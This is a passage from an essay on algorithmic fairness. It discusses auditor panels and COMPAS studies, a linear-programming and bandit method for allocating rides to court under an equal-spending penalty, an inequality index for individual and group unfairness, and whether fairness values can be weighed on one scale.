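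Bechavod and Roth expect a well-chosen panel to reduce the biases of any single auditor. This is reasonable when the auditors' biases differ, or when some notice what others miss. Someone who has often been stopped by the police for no reason may read a long arrest record differently from someone who hasn't. But the voting rule determines whether that person's view has any effect. On a panel of five, a lone auditor who doesn't share the others' bias can establish a breach at γ = 20% but not at 60%. At 20%, a lone auditor whose objection comes from prejudice can also establish one.

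Ilvento proposes a spot check in which the system asks an arbiter whether a trait such as race should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with race removed or changed. A different answer is a warning sign that race may have influenced the original judgement.

Nguyen and colleagues showed the defendants' race to only some of their participants. Those who saw it answered "fair" 56% of the time, and those who didn't answered "fair" 54% of the time, which is not a significant difference. These overall shares could still hide a bias. If seeing race made participants accept a high-risk label more readily for black defendants and less readily for white ones, the two effects could cancel out across the pairs.

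Shah omitted race from the defendants' profiles, but the task's heading showed which group they belonged to, and their arrest records would still reflect any bias in policing.

### Noise, disagreement and incommensurability

Fleiss' kappa can't show why annotators disagree. They may be careless or biased, they may hold opposing moral views, or they may be comparing things that have no common measure. Separating these causes would require different questions from those used in the COMPAS studies.

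Noise is the easiest source of disagreement to identify, because a researcher can ask the same person the same question a few weeks later and see how often the answer changes. None of the three COMPAS studies describes doing this, so nobody knows how much of the annotators' disagreement would remain if they were more careful.

Moral disagreement should produce answers that are stable for each person but differ between people, even after everyone has seen the same evidence. One could fit a separate metric to each person's answers and test it on answers left out of the fitting. If the metrics predict well but differ from one another, the annotators have different exchange rates. This test needs many answers from each person. A Mahalanobis metric over Shah's seven features has 28 free parameters, so the 50 yes-or-no answers from each of Jung and colleagues' students would be far too few. Shah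 pooled the annotators' answers by majority vote before fitting the metrics, which removes the individual differences this test needs.

A metric might fit one person's judgments poorly because it lacks a feature that matters to that person, so a poor fit would not prove that the person's values are incommensurable. For example, someone might consider whether a defendant's arrests have become rarer, while the metric includes only the total number of arrests. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) studies this difference between a feature's total and its trajectory over time.

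Bias can look like either agreement or disagreement, depending on how many people share it, so the spot check is still needed when agreement is high. The check also requires a moral judgement about which features should be irrelevant, and people disagree about some features, such as age. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants used age to defend different labels in about three in five of the written reasons that mentioned it, often arguing that a younger person has more years left in which to offend. Someone who thinks a court should not punish people for being young would call this bias.

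To find incommensurability, researchers would have to let people decline to rank. With yes-or-no questions, people have to choose, and someone who can't compare two cases may answer at random and look careless. Ilvento improves on this by letting arbiters answer "too close to call", but she treats that answer as meaning that the two distances are nearly equal. An arbiter might give the same answer because an old assault and several recent thefts are too different to weigh against each other.

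One could tell these apart by removing thefts from Tess's record one at a time. Suppose the arbiter always notices that removing a single theft brings Tess closer to Ray, but still can't say whether Ray is more like Tess or Sam after four thefts are removed. Then the two distances were not nearly equal by the arbiter's own standard, and no metric fits the judgements, as with Fleisher's Bridget and Claire. If the arbiter gives the same answers on another day and after more thought, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

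Even then, Regan could reply that the arbiter just doesn't know how the two distances compare. The arbiter could give the same answers to every question whether there is a fact they don't know or no fact to know.

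## Paying for rides to court, with a trade-off set by survey

People who cannot say which of two defendants is more like a third may still be able to choose between two policies. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) builds on such choices. It combines a social benefit and a concern for equal treatment of groups in one formula, with an explicit exchange rate between them, and uses an algorithm to find the best policy.

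The example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. When an American defendant misses a court date, the judge will often issue a warrant, which can lead to arrest and weeks or months in jail. Some people miss court because they have no way to get there. A public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, could pay for rides, but not for everyone.

The office would get the most people to court by giving rides to the clients whose chance of appearing rises most per dollar. That favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than white clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the effect from 22,283 of the county's cases, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets a ride appears. With a budget of $80,000, the office would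 spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

### One formula for appearances and equal spending

The formula gives each policy π a score:

U(π) = average value of the outcomes − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|

In the simplest version, an outcome has value 1 if the client appears in court and 0 if not. The weight λ_g is the number of appearances per client that makes up for a $1 gap between group g and the average. The policy must also stay within the budget. Policymakers can use more elaborate values, such as a higher value for an appearance by a client whom the police often stop, since a warrant is then more likely to end in jail.

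Because the gaps appear as absolute values, this is not yet a linear program. The standard fix is to add a variable for each group that must be at least as large as the group's gap in either direction. A larger variable lowers the score, so the best solution sets each variable equal to the size of its group's gap. A computer can then solve a problem with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help in a second or two.

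To see what the weight does, suppose an office has $1,000 to spend on rides for 200 clients, half of whom live near the courthouse and half far away. A ride costs $10 for a near client and $25 for a distant one. It would raise the chance of appearing in court by 40 percentage points for every distant client. Among the near clients, it would raise that chance by 40 points for 50 of them, 30 points for another 25 and 22 points for the last 25. The scores in the table cover all 200 clients and use the same weight for both groups.

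| Spending on near and distant clients | Rides | Extra appearances | Score if λ = 0.001 | Score if λ = 0.002 | Score if λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $0 | 100 and 0 | 33 | **31** | 29 | 25 |
| $750 and $250 | 75 and 10 | 31.5 | 30.5 | **29.5** | 27.5 |
| $500 and $500 | 50 and 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 | **28** |

In the first row, the office spends $10 on each near client and nothing on each distant one, so spending per client in each group is $5 from the average. With a weight of 0.004, the penalty is 0.004 × (5 + 5) × 200, or 8 appearances. The first row is best at the lowest weight, the second at the middle weight and the third at the highest.

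### What the survey measured

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and choosing the weight that best fits their answers. The weight then summarises preferences people already have about outcomes.

In an illustrative survey, 136 Americans considered an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. A graphic showed several ways to divide the rides, including one that maximised court appearances and one that gave each group half the rides. The vast majority of respondents would give up some appearances to provide more rides for Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but preferences varied widely within each party.

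Chohlas-Wood and colleagues chose the weight of 0.004 themselves, as a mild preference for equal spending, rather than taking it from the survey. They could not have applied the survey answers directly, because the survey was about shares of rides and the formula is about spending. In the example, equal spending pays for 50 rides for nearby clients and 20 for distant ones.

Some respondents wanted Black clients to get more than half the rides. When that would mean fewer court appearances, no weight on equal shares can produce that answer, because going beyond equal shares makes both parts of the score worse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that one could set a different target for each group. The public would then have to choose a target as well as an exchange rate, and the respondents' answers suggest that people would disagree about both. A county could average their preferences or take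 a vote, but the survey doesn't show which method it should use.

### Learning the policy while helping people

An office with a new programme does not know how much rides help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore combine the linear program with bandit algorithms, which learn the effects of different actions while trying to choose good ones.

1. Help the first few clients at random.
2. Estimate from their results how much each kind of help raises each type of client's chance of appearing.
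3. Solve the linear program with these estimates, and treat the next client accordingly.
4. Record whether that client appears, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm has to try options it knows little about, and it can do so in three ways. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method uses optimistic estimates, so an option with uncertain effects looks attractive until the data show otherwise. Thompson sampling draws its estimates at random from the plausible ones. The ε-greedy method uses its best estimates but occasionally picks an option at random.

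Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients. Each client could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and the budget averaged $5 per client. UCB and Thompson sampling lost much less utility while learning than a randomised trial did, and learned better policies for later clients. The next table shows how far average spending on Vietnamese clients fell below $5.

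| Method | No penalty (λ = 0) | With penalty (λ = 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| ε-greedy | $2.38 | $1.29 |

The penalty reduced the shortfall by about a dollar with each method. Switching from UCB to Thompson sampling, without the penalty, reduced it by about as much. An official who knew the right exchange rate would still have to check how equally the office was spending its money.

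The results show that an algorithm can follow an exchange rate once it is given one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the law may forbid real offices to use race in allocating rides, and that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might keep more people out of jail than rides would.

### One index for individual and group unfairness

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, put individual and group unfairness on one scale without asking anyone for a weight. They borrow an index that economists use to measure income inequality, and apply it to the benefits people get from an algorithm's decisions. Someone who gets the decision they deserve has a benefit of 1, someone who gets an undeserved favourable decision has 2, and someone wrongly refused has 0. If b_i is person i's benefit, μ the average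 benefit and n the number of people, the index is

E = (1/2n) Σ [(b_i/μ)² − 1]

The inequality index is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's average benefit. The within-group part is the sum of the inequality inside each group, weighted by the group's share of the population and by (μ_g/μ)², where μ_g is the group's average benefit and μ is the population's.

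Suppose a bank makes the right decision about four applicants from group A and three from group B, but wrongly refuses a fourth from B. To help B, it then approves another B applicant, who cannot repay.

| | Benefits in A | Benefits in B | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| After | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

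The groups now have equal average benefits, but total unfairness has risen by three quarters because one B applicant gets more than he deserves while another still gets less. Approving the applicant the bank wrongly refused would have eliminated all the unfairness, but the bank would need to know who she is.

Speicher and colleagues prove a general version. Among the models that meet some standard of accuracy, one has the lowest total unfairness. Any other model that meets the standard, and is chosen only because it has less unfairness between groups, must have more unfairness within groups and more in total. They found the same pattern in the COMPAS data when they trained models to have similar rates of wrongly labeling white and non-white defendants as future offenders. As they tightened this requirement, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also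 rose over part of the range.

For one standard type of model on these data, the between-group part of the index never exceeded about 0.01, while the total reached almost 0.6. The index treats a unit of inequality between groups as exactly as bad as a unit within them, so these figures do not show that unfairness between races hardly matters. Someone who thinks inequality between groups is ten times as bad would score the bank at 0.163 before the change and 0.125 after it, and so would approve of the change. The mathematics of inequality does not show that equal weighting is morally correct.

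The benefit values also need a defence. With these values, rejecting everyone rightly counts as unfair on the index, whereas the Lipschitz condition permits it. But if only one of ten applicants deserves a loan, rejecting everyone scores 0.056 and approving everyone scores 0.012. The lower score is the fairer one, so approving everyone counts as fairer even though it is wrong about nine applicants and rejecting everyone is wrong about only one. Speicher and colleagues say that other values may suit other tasks.

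### From choices to exchange rates

Someone could argue that these disputes over the correct rate don't matter, because everyone who acts already uses one. An office with $1,000 for rides has to allocate it somehow. If it picks the middle row of the table of rides, it gives up 1.5 appearances to halve the gap in spending but refuses to give up another 3.5 to close it. Any weight between 0.0015 and 0.0035 fits that choice. An office that refuses to discuss weights and insists on equal spending has also picked a row. As Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put it, rules such as equal false negative rates balance the competing aims implicitly.

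It also makes sense to use the same rate everywhere, because inconsistent rates can reduce total appearances without making spending any more equal overall. Suppose two such offices make opposite choices, with one spending equally and the other spending everything on near clients. Together they get 61 extra appearances. If both chose the middle row, they would get 63, and their spending gaps would add up to the same amount.

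But a choice can be consistent with a weight that did not guide it. Adele, who could not rank a charity job and a professorship, still has to take one of them. An official may likewise think that neither of the first two rows is better than the other, and pick one because the programme starts on Monday. If adding one more appearance to the first row would not make her think it better, the small-improvement argument implies that she has no exact weight, even though her choice will be consistent with many exact weights. The argument about the two offices gives her a reason to adopt a rate and keep to it, but any consistent rate would avoid the waste, so the argument does not show that there was a correct rate to discover.

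In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, McCay summarises a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* that takes the possibility of incommensurable values seriously. McCay gives examples from legal work, where justice may conflict with efficiency, or rights with risk. McCay expects such conflicts to slow the automation of this work, and asks how to align an AI agent that must choose between outcomes it cannot compare on a shared scale. McCay's suggestions include building models that recognise such choices and testing how well they handle them. A later post, *an incommensurability benchmark*, extends the concern to AI systems that choose which research problems matter.

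The first of two objections from a commenter on McCay's summary is that every action has some chance of trading one incommensurable value against another, so anyone who believed in such values could never decide anything. This does not follow, because in many comparisons the same option is better at every exchange rate between the values. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that handing out rides at random gives groups equal shares but gets fewer people to court than choosing clients carefully within each group. Careful selection is better whatever weight equal shares are given. Where the weight does matter, it can still be permissible to choose an option without thinking it the best.

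The other objection is harder to answer. Even someone who thinks two values are probably incommensurable should give some credence to their having a common measure, and if only that possibility supplies reasons to act, they should act as though it were true. An official split evenly between weights of 0.001 and 0.004 could average the scores in the table and choose the middle row, which gets 29 against 28 for each of the others. This is workable, but it requires a probability for each possible weight, and someone who doubts that any such weight exists may have no basis for those probabilities. The objection also assumes that incommensurable values supply no reasons, but the official has strong reasons both to get people to court and to spend equally, and lacks only a way to measure one against the other.

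### What a choice between two cases can miss

A person with settled views about fairness may still be unable to express them through the usual survey questions. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study surveys that describe one case at a time and ask which of two decisions a person prefers. Researchers use similar questions to learn similarity metrics.

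Their proof needs only two people. Suppose there is one ride on Monday and one on Tuesday, and each can go to Ana or Ben, who would benefit equally. There are four possible rules, and an egalitarian wants one of the two that give each person a ride. A researcher asks who should get Monday's ride. The egalitarian answer is whoever doesn't get Tuesday's ride, but the researcher doesn't say who that is. Two of the four rules favour Ana and the other two favour Ben equally strongly, so they cancel out. The same happens with the question about Tuesday.

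Flanigan and Si prove that when concerns cancel in this way, no amount of data lets a researcher distinguish the answers of a person who has them from those of an otherwise identical person who doesn't. The researcher would conclude that the egalitarian doesn't care who gets the rides, and might adopt a rule that gives both to Ana.

The proof assumes that people give equal consideration to every possible rule for the other cases. A real respondent may suspect that Ben usually loses out and favour him for that reason. The answers would then contain some trace of the concern, though perhaps a misleading one. The survey about rides avoids this problem because it asked people to choose among whole allocations. An office that instead asked which of two clients should get a ride could miss the preference for equal shares that most respondents expressed.

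Forced choices can also hide conflict within a person. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person adds up the strength of the reasons on each side. They are indifferent if both totals are small, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflicted if both are large and close together, as when it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. The two cases look the same in a survey that requires a choice. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately.

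Even if a person reported conflict, that would not prove that their values are incommensurable. The model measures all the reasons on one scale, and a small improvement to one option may leave the totals too close together to end the conflict. The model can therefore reproduce the small-improvement pattern with ordinary numbers, as can a semiorder, which ranks two things only if they differ by more than a threshold.

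### Trade-offs between models and between values

The conflict between court appearances and equal spending is between outcomes, but much of the debate about fairness in machine learning concerns properties of models, such as accuracy and equal error rates. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a trade-off between such properties is not necessarily a trade-off between the values people associate with them.

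Fazelpour first explains that a formal trade-off exists only if no model a developer could train both satisfies a fairness constraint and is nearly as accurate as the best one. Often some model does both, because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their effects on groups. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites cases in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

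Fazelpour argues that even where the formal trade-off is real, its effect on values depends on whether the properties measure what matters, how the model fits into a larger system of decisions, and what happens over time. Giving up some of the model's accuracy can promote both accurate decisions and fairness. The ride programme illustrates the first point. Suppose one client has a 60% chance of missing court, which a ride would lower only to 55% because transport isn't the main problem. Another has a 30% chance, which a ride would lower to zero. A model that predicts missed dates perfectly ranks the first client higher, but a ride reduces the second client's risk by six times as much. An office could get more people to court by using a model that is worse at predicting missed dates but better at predicting the effect of a ride.

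Fazelpour does not claim that all conflicts between values disappear on closer inspection, and expects new ones to come to light. In the example with 200 clients, a conflict remains even though the office knows exactly what each ride would achieve. It still has to accept fewer court appearances to spend more equally.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend keeping several inconsistent metrics rather than resolving the conflicts between them, because each metric represents some people's understanding of fairness and dropping one would exclude their view. For each metric, a developer would set a range of acceptable results and record whose values the metric reflects and what it leaves out. They answer the objection that regulators need a single clear standard by arguing that a set of tolerance ranges can be just as clear. They cite a study of 18 datasets that found many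 models nearly satisfying fairness criteria that no model can satisfy exactly together.

Dai and Xiao also argue that training a model on conflicting objectives makes it more reliable on new data. This is usually done by minimising a weighted sum of the objectives, which again requires exchange rates between them. Tolerance ranges avoid exchange rates as long as some option passes every test. If the office requires at least 30 extra appearances and allows neither group to be more than $3 from the average, the option in the middle row of the table passes and the other two fail. If it tightens the second limit to $1, it can get at most 29.4 extra appearances, so no option passes. The office must then weigh appearances against equal spending to decide which limit to relax.
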